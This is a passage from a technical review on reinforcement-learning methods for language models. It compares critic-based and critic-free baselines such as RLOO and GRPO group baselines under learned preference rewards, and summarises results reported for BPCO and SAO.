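There is less evidence about rewards learned from human preferences. The RLOO experiments of 2024 are the most direct test described so far, and in them REINFORCE without a critic did slightly better than a similar method with one. The models in those experiments gave short answers, so the critic had less credit to divide among tokens and the alternatives to GRPO had less noise to remove. A learned reward model also gives graded scores, so responses to the same prompt rarely tie, and a group baseline leaves fewer of them without a training signal than it does with right-or-wrong rewards.

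Two recent results come closer to preference training. Qi, Zhou and Lee report that BPCO also improved learning when the reward came from a written rubric. Hou and colleagues simulated users whose preferred writing style changed during training, and a language model judged quality and style. SAO's critic adjusted to each change faster than a running mean of the last 128 rewards. Hou and colleagues didn't test a group baseline, which wouldn't lag in the same way because it uses only current responses. They caution that their conclusions may not transfer to RLHF without agents or to tasks with shorter responses.
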